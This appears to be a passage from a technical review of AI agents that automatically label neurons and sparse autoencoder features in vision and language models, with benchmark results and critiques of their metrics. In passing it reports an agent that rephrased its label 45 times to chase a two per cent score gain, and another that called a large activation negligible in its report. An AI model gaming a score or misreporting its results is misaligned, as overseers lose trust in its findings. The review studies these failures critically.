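The initial selection of 50 neurons, made before MAIA was involved, accounted for 4.8 of the 10.6 percentage points gained, and MAIA's choices added the other 5.8. Its advantage over MILAN's labels makes sense, since a neuron whose top images all show corgis on a beach could be detecting the dogs or the beach. MAIA could test which by generating an image of a corgi in the snow. It often tested all four breeds in several settings.

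The conditions suited MAIA unusually well. The Spawrious pictures came from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is closely related to MAIA's own image generator, so MAIA's test images probably resembled the network's training images. MAIA's instructions also listed the possible backgrounds and told it to reject neurons that depended on context, but did not specify which background went with which breed.

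The method in the last row of the table used only 320 balanced pictures and no agent, and it did better. It is probably the better choice for anyone who knows that the background is the problem and can collect such pictures, while MAIA is more useful when nobody has them.

### How the experiments go wrong

An edited image is a controlled test only if the edit works. In the bowtie example, suppose the editor changes the cat's collar and leaves the bowtie alone. Both versions then produce a high activation, and the bowtie appears irrelevant. Shaham and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and that Stable Diffusion had trouble with negative requests, such as a flagpole without a flag. They told MAIA to request replacements instead of removals, which reduced the errors, but some of the remaining errors still led it to the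 wrong label.

Later work with other tools had the same difficulty. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed a volcano from a photograph, and the activation of a neuron labeled "volcano" dropped almost to zero. Other edits failed to remove the object or damaged the rest of the picture, so when a result was unexpected, the researchers could not always tell whether the label was wrong or the edit was flawed.

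MAIA also drew conclusions from too little evidence. In one session, a generated underwater scene activated the neuron more than any ImageNet exemplar. MAIA then stopped testing and wrote a label specific to that picture. A few more underwater scenes, and some pictures of other places, would have shown whether the water mattered. The human experts typically ran seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 on difficult ones.

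MAIA's instructions were to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments, which may have encouraged this confirmation bias. But a low activation is often the result that disproves a hypothesis. If the label is "underwater scenes" and the next underwater scene produces almost no response, the label should change.

### MAIA changes the picture, never the network

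MIT CSAIL's project page for MAIA describes image editing as a causal intervention on the input. This is accurate, because a successful edit can show that a bowtie makes the neuron fire. But as with the full-stop neurons, the edit can't show how the neuron's firing affects the rest of the network, such as whether it makes the answer "bow tie" or "groom" more likely.

MAIA sends images to the target and reads its internal activations, so it isn't a text-only agent. But `system.neuron` accepts only images, and none of MAIA's tools can set an activation to a chosen value, which some later agents can do. Even in the dog experiment, MAIA only sorted the neurons. The researchers then discarded the ones it had rejected and refitted the classifier.

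### Later vision agents

MAIA can study a classifier's output the same way it studies a neuron, by looking for settings in which the score for a class is unexpectedly high or low. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, SAIA, for this task. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has much the same tools as MAIA. The main change is that SAIA must test its conclusion before it can finish.

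Suppose SAIA concludes that a model detects teddy bears more readily in educational settings. A separate copy of Claude writes prompts for teddy bears in such settings and for teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator makes pictures from the prompts, and the model being studied scores them. If the average scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts a new round of experiments. In this example, the highest scores came from pictures of children interacting with the bears, so SAIA narrowed its explanation. SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

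This procedure addresses one of MAIA's weaknesses by requiring pictures that should score low if the conclusion is right. It can still accept a conclusion that is close but wrong. For example, if most generated classrooms contain children, "educational settings" could pass the test even though the children cause the high scores.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models, each an object detector with a known dependence on something else, such as a beach behind a bird. SAIA outperformed versions without self-reflection, and its explanations generally improved from round to round. On real models, it found that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding matters for self-driving cars, which must also detect people who cross elsewhere.

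Later work has tried to make the approach cheaper or simpler. At a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, including Shaham, presented OpenMAIA, a version built on open-source models. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider both MAIA and OpenMAIA complex and hard to follow, and their own method, LINE, does much less. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes its score. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a broader concept that summarises the top three, and LINE returns whichever concept scored highest.

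For one neuron, the scoreboard began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model proposed a better label than the initial vocabulary offered for 25 per cent of neurons. A small model can manage this loop because it only has to suggest a phrase, whereas MAIA's model has to plan and write working code. LINE also outperformed CLIP-Dissect on a standard benchmark, with an average score of 0.95 against 0.84. The score is roughly the chance that a picture of the label activates the neuron more than a control picture does.

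LINE has no editing tool, however, and it always searches for higher activations. On a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, it may keep refining its description of one and never find the other. Its results also depend on the initial labels. When none of those labels related to graduation clothes, LINE did not find a feature that responds to such clothes.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, recommend agents like MAIA for naming a few dozen features but consider them too expensive for a sparse autoencoder's whole dictionary. Their method first selects the features that a particular classification task needs, which leaves few enough for an agent to name and a person to check. They want the person to check both each feature's name and how the classifier uses it, since an agent might correctly label a feature "snow" while the classifier uses it to recognise huskies.

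## Agents that explain language-model features by writing test sentences

An agent studying a language model can edit its test inputs exactly, which MAIA could not always do with images. To test whether a feature responds only to "can't" or to negative contractions in general, the agent replaces "can't" with "won't", keeps the rest of the sentence the same, and compares the feature's activation on the two versions. Several agents study sparse autoencoder features this way. It is harder to tell than their headline results suggest whether these experiments produce better labels than reading the top-activating texts once.

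### SAGE's four roles

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. The explainer reads the ten texts that most strongly activate a feature and writes four competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the designer writes a short sentence that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is true. The analyser interprets the activations, and the reviewer decides what happens next.

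The reviewer can accept a hypothesis, reject it, or refine it if it is partly right. A fourth option, confusingly called "refute", keeps the hypothesis but orders a different test to find out why the prediction failed. At the end, the reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence, can request more tests, and combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found zero activation for both, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature responds to locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" and confirmed that it did not activate this feature.

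Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot labels that GPT-5 wrote from the same texts. They tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. For the first measure, a model wrote new sentences from the label alone, and the score was the share that activated the feature at more than half its highest known level. Averaged over all layers, SAGE scored 0.59 and the one-shot labels 0.30. The second measure was the correlation between predicted and real activations, as in OpenAI's scoring of neuron labels, but on held-out texts. SAGE averaged 0.71 and the one-shot labels 0.64.

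The smaller gain is probably the better guide. The first measure tests how well SAGE writes sentences that activate the feature, which it already does repeatedly while forming its label. That measure also doesn't penalise a label for being too narrow. If a feature responds to all road vehicles, the label "buses" can score perfectly. The held-out texts include weaker activations, so they can reveal some of what a narrow label omits.

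*From Input to Output* later reran SAGE on 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, as a comparison for its own agent, DAFI. The test used sentences that fit the label and near misses that fell just outside it. If A is the share of fitting sentences that activated the feature and B is the share of near misses that did not, the score is

2AB / (A + B)

SAGE scored 78.3 per cent and DAFI 91.4 per cent. Before any refinement, DAFI's hypotheses had already scored 82.1 per cent. One likely reason is that DAFI is instructed to state explicit exclusions, which the near misses test.

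### InterpAgent's matched sentences and seven metrics

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, InterpAgent, starts from a one-shot label and tests each hypothesis on twelve positive sentences and twelve matched controls. Each control resembles a positive sentence except in the property being tested. If the hypothesis is informal French, a positive sentence might be "T'as redémarré ton ordi ?" and its control "Have you restarted your computer?" If only the French sentence activates the feature, the topic can't explain the activation.

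InterpAgent also has a program that searches for features or neurons that distinguish one group of prompts from the others. In a small model trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that researchers had earlier linked by hand to closing quotation marks. It missed one that fires on both single and double quotes, because the prompts contrasted one kind of quote with the other and so could reveal only neurons that respond differently to the two.

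InterpAgent scores each hypothesis on seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a model can use the label to pick out activating texts from a mixed set |
| Fuzzing | How often a model agrees that randomly highlighted words caused the activation |
| "Surprisal" | How much better activating texts fit the label than other texts do, as rated by a model |
| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning |
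| Judge | A model's overall rating of the label against the top-activating texts |
| Effect size | The gap between activations on positive sentences and controls |
| p-value | How easily chance could produce that gap |

The effect size is d = (ā₊ − ā₋)/s, where ā₊ and ā₋ are the average activations on the positive sentences and the controls, and s is their pooled standard deviation. InterpAgent ranks the competing hypotheses on each metric and averages the seven ranks. It then revises a hypothesis's wording to improve its weakest metrics.

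Only the last two metrics directly measure how the feature responds to the agent's new sentences, and they nearly always agree because both depend on the same gap. The fuzzing metric is also odd because it counts only agreement, even though a correct judge should often disagree, since randomly highlighted words often have nothing to do with the activation.

### The French feature

The feature whose one-shot label missed informal French shows both the value of the tests and how noisy they are. These are its five candidate labels, slightly shortened:

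| Label | Round | Effect size d | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French, particularly about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | Refinement 2 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | Refinement 1 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Informal French and colloquial expressions about technology | Refinement 4 | 1.39 | 3.21 |
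| Informal French and colloquial phrases about technology and troubleshooting | Refinement 3 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting | One-shot | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The sentences for the one-shot label produced no gap, probably because the feature didn't activate on any of them. Three of the four French labels produced large gaps, so French clearly matters.

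But refinements 1 and 3 mean practically the same thing, and one has an effect size of 2.24 while the other has −0.72. The negative value means that the controls activated the feature more than the positive sentences did. The labels can't explain that difference, so it must come from the particular sentences the agent wrote. A ranking based on one batch of sentences can't reliably separate labels this similar.

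The batches may also be smaller than they appear. With n sentences in each group, the test statistic is t = d√(n/2). Refinement 4 has d = 1.39 and a reported p-value of 0.026. Groups of twelve would give a p-value of about 0.002, while groups of six give between 0.02 and 0.03. The other published values also fit groups of six. InterpAgent probably divides its 24 sentences among four kinds, including edge cases and adversarial examples, and compares only the plain positives with the plain negatives.

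All four refinements also kept the one-shot label's reference to technology. Informal French about cooking or football would show whether it belongs there.

### How often the refined label wins

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label ranked first for 63.5 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms one-shot labelling. However, each one-shot label was ranked against up to four refinements. If all five labels were equally good, a refinement would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance.

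The paper's appendix shows how often each round produced the winner:

| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
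| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

If the one-shot label and each refinement were equally good, each would win a fifth of the contests. With Gemini, the one-shot label won almost exactly that share. With Claude it won 10 of 60, which is within chance of the expected 12 by a wide margin. With GPT-4o mini it won far more than a fifth, and on layer 13 it won more than twice as often as any single refinement. Later rounds do not consistently beat earlier ones either. The share of wins rises slightly from round to round with Claude, but falls from 27 to 13 per cent with Gemini on layer 13.

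The refinements did this poorly even though InterpAgent had revised them to improve the same metrics that decided the ranking. The comparison may underrate them, however, because the 80 per cent figure assumes that the five labels vary independently, and refinements tend to resemble one another. If all four were identical, the one-shot label would win half the time by luck, so its 21 per cent win rate with Gemini could reflect a real improvement from refinement. A better test would compare the one-shot label with the final refinement alone, on sentences that were not used to write either. Until someone does that, the win rates are not evidence that refinement works.

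DAFI compares first and final hypotheses more directly, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across 250 features, the score based on fitting sentences and near misses rose from 83.3 to 93.3 per cent. The weaker of the two components, A or B, improved for 35 per cent of features and stayed the same for 64 per cent. DAFI used these scores to choose which round to keep, so selection explains part of the rise, but a ten-point gain is still better evidence than InterpAgent's win rates.

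Selection alone can produce high-scoring labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents* compared an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with Delphi, a standard tool for one-shot labelling. On 27 features the agent averaged 81.6 per cent and Delphi 83.8 per cent. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both. The agent came to use much the same method. In one run it stopped experimenting and rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a two per cent improvement.

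These scores may also undervalue careful labels. Human experts who could test their own sentences averaged only 67.6 per cent. For one feature, an expert's label covering "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that detailed qualifications confused the scoring model. The agent may therefore have learned something from its experiments even if its score only ties with Delphi's. For example, on a feature that Delphi had attributed to the word "on", the agent correctly identified nouns related to television.

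### Features with several meanings

A feature may respond to two unrelated things, in which case a single label will be wrong, so SAGE accepts more than one hypothesis. Its explanation of one feature in Qwen3-4B has two parts, the noun "amnesty" and the words "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The explanation excludes similar words such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster".

InterpAgent flags a feature as having several meanings when at least two labels with different meanings score well enough and neither beats the other on every metric. For example, it flagged a feature whose top two labels were "Coding snippets and equations", from the search program, and a one-shot label about medical research. The one-shot label ranked above every refinement.

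The labels' ranks do not match their activation results. The coding label had an effect size of 13.07, and the medical label only 0.99, with a p-value of 0.064. A refinement about pharmacology and geometry had an effect size of 8.54 but ranked below the medical label, because the ranking ignores the size of a gap and five of the seven metrics score wording or texts rather than activations. The feature may well have a second meaning, but pharmacology and geometry are better evidence for it than medical research is. The feature could also have one broad meaning, such as technical notation. Testing medical prose without symbols and simple code without scientific terms would help distinguish these explanations.

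*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for several meanings in each neuron from the start, because neurons are often polysemantic. A model describes everything that seems to activate a neuron, a second step splits the description into single conditions, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. The system then rewords each group's explanation for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts activations on held-out text. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

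NeuronScope's rewording raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 over its own first draft. Some of this gain comes from selection, because the system chose its rewordings by the same measure that Liu and colleagues report.

NeuronScope never writes test sentences, which left a likely error undetected in one of its examples. When it shows texts to the model that writes the explanations, it puts double curly brackets around the words that activated the neuron. One of the six final explanations for a neuron in Llama is that it responds to unusual or empty double curly brackets. That almost certainly describes the highlighting, which the neuron never received. Running the same sentence with and without brackets would have exposed the error. Six also overstates the number of distinct explanations, since two of the others concern the start of code comments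 and two concern faulty or unfinished code.

### Do inexplicable features become explicable?

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) makes the strongest case for such agents. Its agents form hypotheses, test them on new text and revise them. For features that are hard to interpret, their explanations predicted activations 7.7 per cent more accurately than those from existing methods. One feature that had looked opaque to the researchers responded to words expressing conceptual parallelism. The researchers argue that many features thought to be uninterpretable may just need more than one attempt to explain.

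Parkhamchuk and Payne found no such advantage on difficult features. They measured difficulty by how widely a feature's activation is spread over different words. On the five most diffuse features, their agent scored 74.2 per cent and Delphi 76.2 per cent. The agent scored higher only on the five most concentrated features, by about two points. Five features are too few to be conclusive, and Haiku is a weak experimenter by current standards. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many of these features have no clean one-sentence explanation because the autoencoder split one concept among several features or merged several concepts into one, which no experiment on the inputs can fix.

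Some individual features can still be explained, and DAFI has a particularly clear example. One of its tools inserts each of the 255,994 tokens in the target model's vocabulary into a short template. FIND's agent had no equivalent of an evenly spaced grid for words, but a model's vocabulary is finite, so an agent can test every token individually.

For one feature, every activation in the scan was zero. DAFI then put "Despite" in front of each token and ran the scan again. This time 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance", perhaps because the feature responds to a good quality that the sentence is about to discount. The final label passed every test, with both fitting sentences and near misses. Because the feature depends on context, a one-word scan could not have found it alone, and the agent had to come up with "Despite" from an unlimited number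 of possible contexts.

A label can score perfectly and still omit part of what a feature responds to. For another feature, the examples on Neuronpedia were mostly the English word "the". DAFI's scan showed that the feature responded to words meaning "in the" in several languages, but a label limited to Italian forms such as "nel" and "nella" scored 100 per cent on both fitting sentences and near misses. The strongest activation among the published examples was 40.25, for the English string "InThe", compared with 17.75 for "Nella". The near misses evidently did not include "InThe".

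### When a feature fires and what it does

This method shows which test sentences activate a feature, and the label is a prediction about all other sentences. It doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. For example, *From Input to Output* describes a feature that responds to tourism, but when the researchers amplified it, the model became more likely to name particular destinations, such as Malibu. For 70.7 per cent of the 215 features with good descriptions of both inputs and effects, the two descriptions differed in meaning.

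*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats descriptions of when a feature fires and descriptions of what it does as separate claims that need separate tests. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could run both kinds of test because it could steer the model as well as write test sentences, but it rarely used steering. Its score depended on predicting when a feature fires, so finding out what the feature does could not improve the score.

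## Finding a feature that also changes behaviour (SAEScientist-Bench, 2026)

The agents in the previous section were given a feature and had to describe it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and asked them to find the feature that best represents it. They then steered the model with each agent's chosen feature. The agents could not steer the model themselves during their search.

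### The search

The target is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model with nine billion parameters. Each task uses a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, attached to layer 9 or layer 20. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, because three concepts appear at both layers.

The agent is text-only, with white-box access. It writes its own texts and can send up to 64 per request. The interface returns either the most active features for each text or measurements of features the agent specifies. Both include each feature's activation and its rank in the full dictionary. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up labels on Neuronpedia. It can make any number of requests within an hour, then submits one feature.

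Claude Opus 5 searched well on the concept "cat". It found a feature that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", where it activated at 44.00 and 24.54. The feature evidently detects the letters "cat". Opus submitted another feature, which scored 30.96 on the sleeping cat, 1.27 on the copycat and zero on the converter.

### Steering and the three scores

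Tan and colleagues test a submitted feature f by adding its direction to Gemma's activations at every token:

h ← h + α d_f

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, d_f is the feature's direction and α is the strength. Gemma responds to 20 ordinary instructions, such as introducing itself in two sentences. It does so once without steering, once with the feature, and once with a random direction of the same length. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. With T for the average rating in each condition, the steering score is

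Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

The second score measures selectivity, using eight texts that express the concept and twelve that don't. Eight of the twelve are near misses, such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. The score is 100 × max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the chance that a randomly chosen text expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen text that doesn't.

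The third score compares the feature's prominence with that of a reference feature, which Tan and colleagues call the Expert. If r_f and r_exp are the two features' average ranks on the eight texts that express the concept, then

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

For Portuguese, the reference had an average rank of 13, while the feature submitted by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, averaged 642.625. Sol's score was 100 × 26 / 655.625, or 3.97, which is harsh for a feature in the top half per cent of the dictionary. The overall score is the average of the three scores.

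### The results

Ten agents attempted every task three times. The table shows five of them, including the best on each measure.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
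| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |

The top three overall scores are too close to rank, because the gaps between them are smaller than the differences often seen between runs of a single agent. The best agents come close to the reference on selectivity but reach little more than half its steering score. Tan and colleagues conclude that a feature can be selective for a concept without being a good way to steer towards it.

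### The Portuguese case

In one set of runs on Portuguese, the ten agents submitted six different features. The last two selectivity scores below are calculated from the activations that Tan and colleagues published.

| Submitted by | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the reference feature) | 100 | 85.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 88.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 84.38 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 0 |
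| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | about 46 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 40 | 0 |

The three selective features made Gemma answer in Portuguese, and the three unselective ones never did. In this case, the agents that failed could have avoided their mistake by interpreting the text experiments better, without a steering tool.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the same passage about a trip to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it had chosen activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus submitted the feature despite this result.

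Sol was more careful. It tested the feature that Sonnet, Grok and Luna submitted and found that it activated at 33.83 on a passage about Sunday mornings but at zero on a request to book a table. The feature Sol eventually chose responded to both. It was not among the 80 most active features on any of Sol's first eight passages, so Sol found it only after widening the search to the top 500. Sol then extended "Obrigado" ("thank you") into a full sentence, and the feature's activation rose from 1.01 to 8.48. A list of Portuguese words gave only 2.58, which suggests that the feature responds mainly to connected Portuguese text.

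Sol also had a good reason to reject the reference feature, because an English passage about the Portuguese language activated it more strongly (33.67) than a Portuguese passage did (20.96). Claude Opus 4.8 found the same problem with a French passage about Brazil. The benchmark's own near misses activate the reference less strongly, so the reference still gets a perfect selectivity score. Sol's feature steered slightly better than the reference, but its overall score was lower (64.24 against 95.00), entirely because of its rank.

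Another agent, GLM-5.2, misread its results on clinical symptoms. It tested its feature on the history of a patient who had no symptoms and got an activation of 70.25, but described this as negligible in its report. The feature probably detects the format of medical notes. When Tan and colleagues steered Gemma with this feature and asked it to introduce itself, Gemma replied that it was a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

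### What excites a feature and what it causes

On real estate listings, text experiments were a worse guide. The reference feature separated the listings from the other texts perfectly but scored only 39.4 for steering. Three agents investigated this concept three times each, and in seven of the nine runs they chose a less selective feature that scored 90.0. Another run produced a feature that was perfectly selective and scored 94.4. (The steering score ignores damage to the answers. With the last of these features, 52.5 per cent of the outputs were broken or severely repetitive.)

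*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder's encoder as detecting features and its decoder as generating activations from them. A text experiment shows what the encoder detects. Steering adds the decoder's direction to the model's activations, and the effect depends on how the rest of the model processes it.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observing activations and outputs is not, in general, enough to determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, two activations are always equal on natural inputs, but only the second affects the output. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet adding to it does not change the output. No amount of natural data can show this, because the two activations differ only when one of them is steered.

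The same problem arises in real models. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked features by how strongly their activations were associated with the answer. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability, but doing the same to the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider tests showed the same pattern. Across four models, their association measure identified the candidate feature with the largest steering effect in only 3 of 28 comparisons.

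They did better with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Gradients identified the right feature in 16 of the 28 comparisons. Computing them requires access to the model's internals but only one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used in training.

Gradient predictions become unreliable when the change to a feature is large. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, they were badly off for most features. Tan and colleagues steered with the Portuguese reference at a strength of 160, while its activations on their Portuguese sentences were between 14 and 26. At such strengths, an agent would probably have to run the steering experiment instead of relying on gradients.

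### What the steering gap measures

Tan and colleagues' agents could not test a feature by steering the model with it. People choosing a feature for steering often run this test, and *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) describes such checks as well established. The 26-point gap between Grok 4.6 and the reference therefore reflects both the lack of this test and a lack of skill. The reported runs can't separate the two, because none gives the agents a steering tool.

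The repeated runs give a rough idea of how much a steering tool might help. If Grok had kept whichever of its three submissions for each concept steered best, its score would have risen from 31.47 to 46.00, closing more than half the gap. An agent with a steering tool could make that choice itself. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same choice would close only 4 points of a 35-point gap, so it would also need better candidates. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the final scores to make the choice.

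Agents also often passed over the reference feature after finding it. In 27 of its 60 investigations, Claude Opus 5 measured the reference directly but submitted a different feature. Steering could have changed some of those decisions. Sonnet 5, by contrast, had the reference in its search results 21 times but did not submit it or test it with the text experiments available.

The way Tan and colleagues chose the references complicates the comparison. The "cat" feature came from a steering preset on Neuronpedia. For concepts without a preset, they found candidates with twelve texts and checked them on twenty more. The same twenty texts were later used to measure selectivity, so the reference's score of 98.92 partly reflects how it was chosen. The procedure also implies that text experiments can lead to features that steer well. But each reference came with a steering strength already set,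 so somebody had probably tried steering with it and may have discarded features that steered badly.

The rules for steering strength also differed between the agents' features and the reference. For an agent's feature, the evaluator tried strengths from half to one and a half times the reference's strength on five practice prompts. It kept only strengths at which all five answers were coherent, and moved to much lower strengths if none qualified. The reference didn't have to pass this check. An agent's feature may have lost points because its best strength was outside the range or produced one incoherent practice answer. The reference might also have scored higher at another strength, since nobody retuned it.

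Both causes probably matter. In the Portuguese failures, the agents seem to have had adequate evidence but reasoned poorly about it, while the real estate results and Grok's variation between runs suggest that a steering tool would help. A direct test would be to run the same agents with and without the tool, choosing every feature's strength by the same rules.

A steering tool would have its own problems. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an early experiment that pushed a feature in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero, although the feature did affect the output. An agent also needs a reason to use the tool, which Parkhamchuk and Payne's scoring did not provide.

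### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

Researchers can also describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to do this without an agent.

The cheaper method, VocabProj, uses only the model's weights. It treats the feature's direction v as if it were the model's final list of activations and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

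w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn activations into scores for the next token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it. A language model then describes the feature from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, is the only one that intervenes on the model. It runs the model on 32 random prompts, fixes the feature at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

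For example, one feature was active on texts about business competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model containing it generated text, then did the same for each of two random features. A judge then had to pick the text that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

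Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved results on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent.

A feature's effects on the model's output can also suggest which inputs will activate it. Some features look dead because no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new inputs based on the tokens these features promote or suppress, and activated 62 per cent of the dead features they tried in Gemma-2's residual stream, the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer. Most of the features they activated needed only a start marker and one token. A text-only agent that can read the model's weights could use VocabProj in the same way, even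 if it cannot intervene on the model.

### DAFI tests both sides and the link between them

DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, does intervene. It writes one hypothesis about the inputs that activate a feature, one about the outputs the feature promotes, and one about how the two are connected. It tests each separately and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

To test the second hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the feature in a text that already activates it and records which next tokens become more or less likely. The score is

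Output score = (P − N) / T

T is the total increase over the tokens whose scores rose most. P is the part of that increase on tokens that fit the hypothesis, and N is the total decrease on tokens that fit it. Suppose amplification raises the score of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The hypothesis "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

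On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7 per cent on average, compared with 27.8 per cent for TokenChange. The comparison favours DAFI because it can revise its answer using the same score, while TokenChange gets one attempt. Most of the advantage probably comes from revision, since on a larger set of 250 features DAFI's first drafts averaged only 32.5 per cent and its revised descriptions averaged 69.5 per cent.

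The share of those 250 features that passed all three tests rose from 8 to 80 per cent. The test of the connection is the least rigorous, since a language model rates the connection from 1 to 5 and 4 is a pass. Two of the researchers independently rated 40 features. One agreed with the model's pass-or-fail decision on 38 and the other on 37. If the pass mark is raised to 5, only 16.4 per cent of the 250 features pass all three tests.

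When a feature's inputs and outputs differ in meaning, the two are usually still related. For example, one feature is active on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading". Only about 7 per cent of the 215 well-described features had no clear link, such as one that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". Parkhamchuk and Payne give a much lower estimate of how often the output side matters, about 15 per cent, but they counted only features that are better explained by their effects than by their inputs, which would probably exclude the truck feature.

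Access to these actions does not guarantee a good explanation. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same underlying experiments and 25 features. On a restricted budget, it passed all three tests on two features. Without the budget restriction, it passed all three on 19 features but used 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million.

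Finally, the researchers used DAFI's descriptions to choose features for steering. They took 500 pairs of concepts and features from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and had a language model judge from DAFI's results which features were likely to work. Across different numbers of retained pairs, the selected features steered 23.2 per cent better than the unfiltered set. An existing filter, which also uses a feature's effect on the output, did slightly worse than no filter. This task was easier than searching a dictionary of 131,072 features, because the candidate features already had concept labels.

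## Agents that intervene inside circuits

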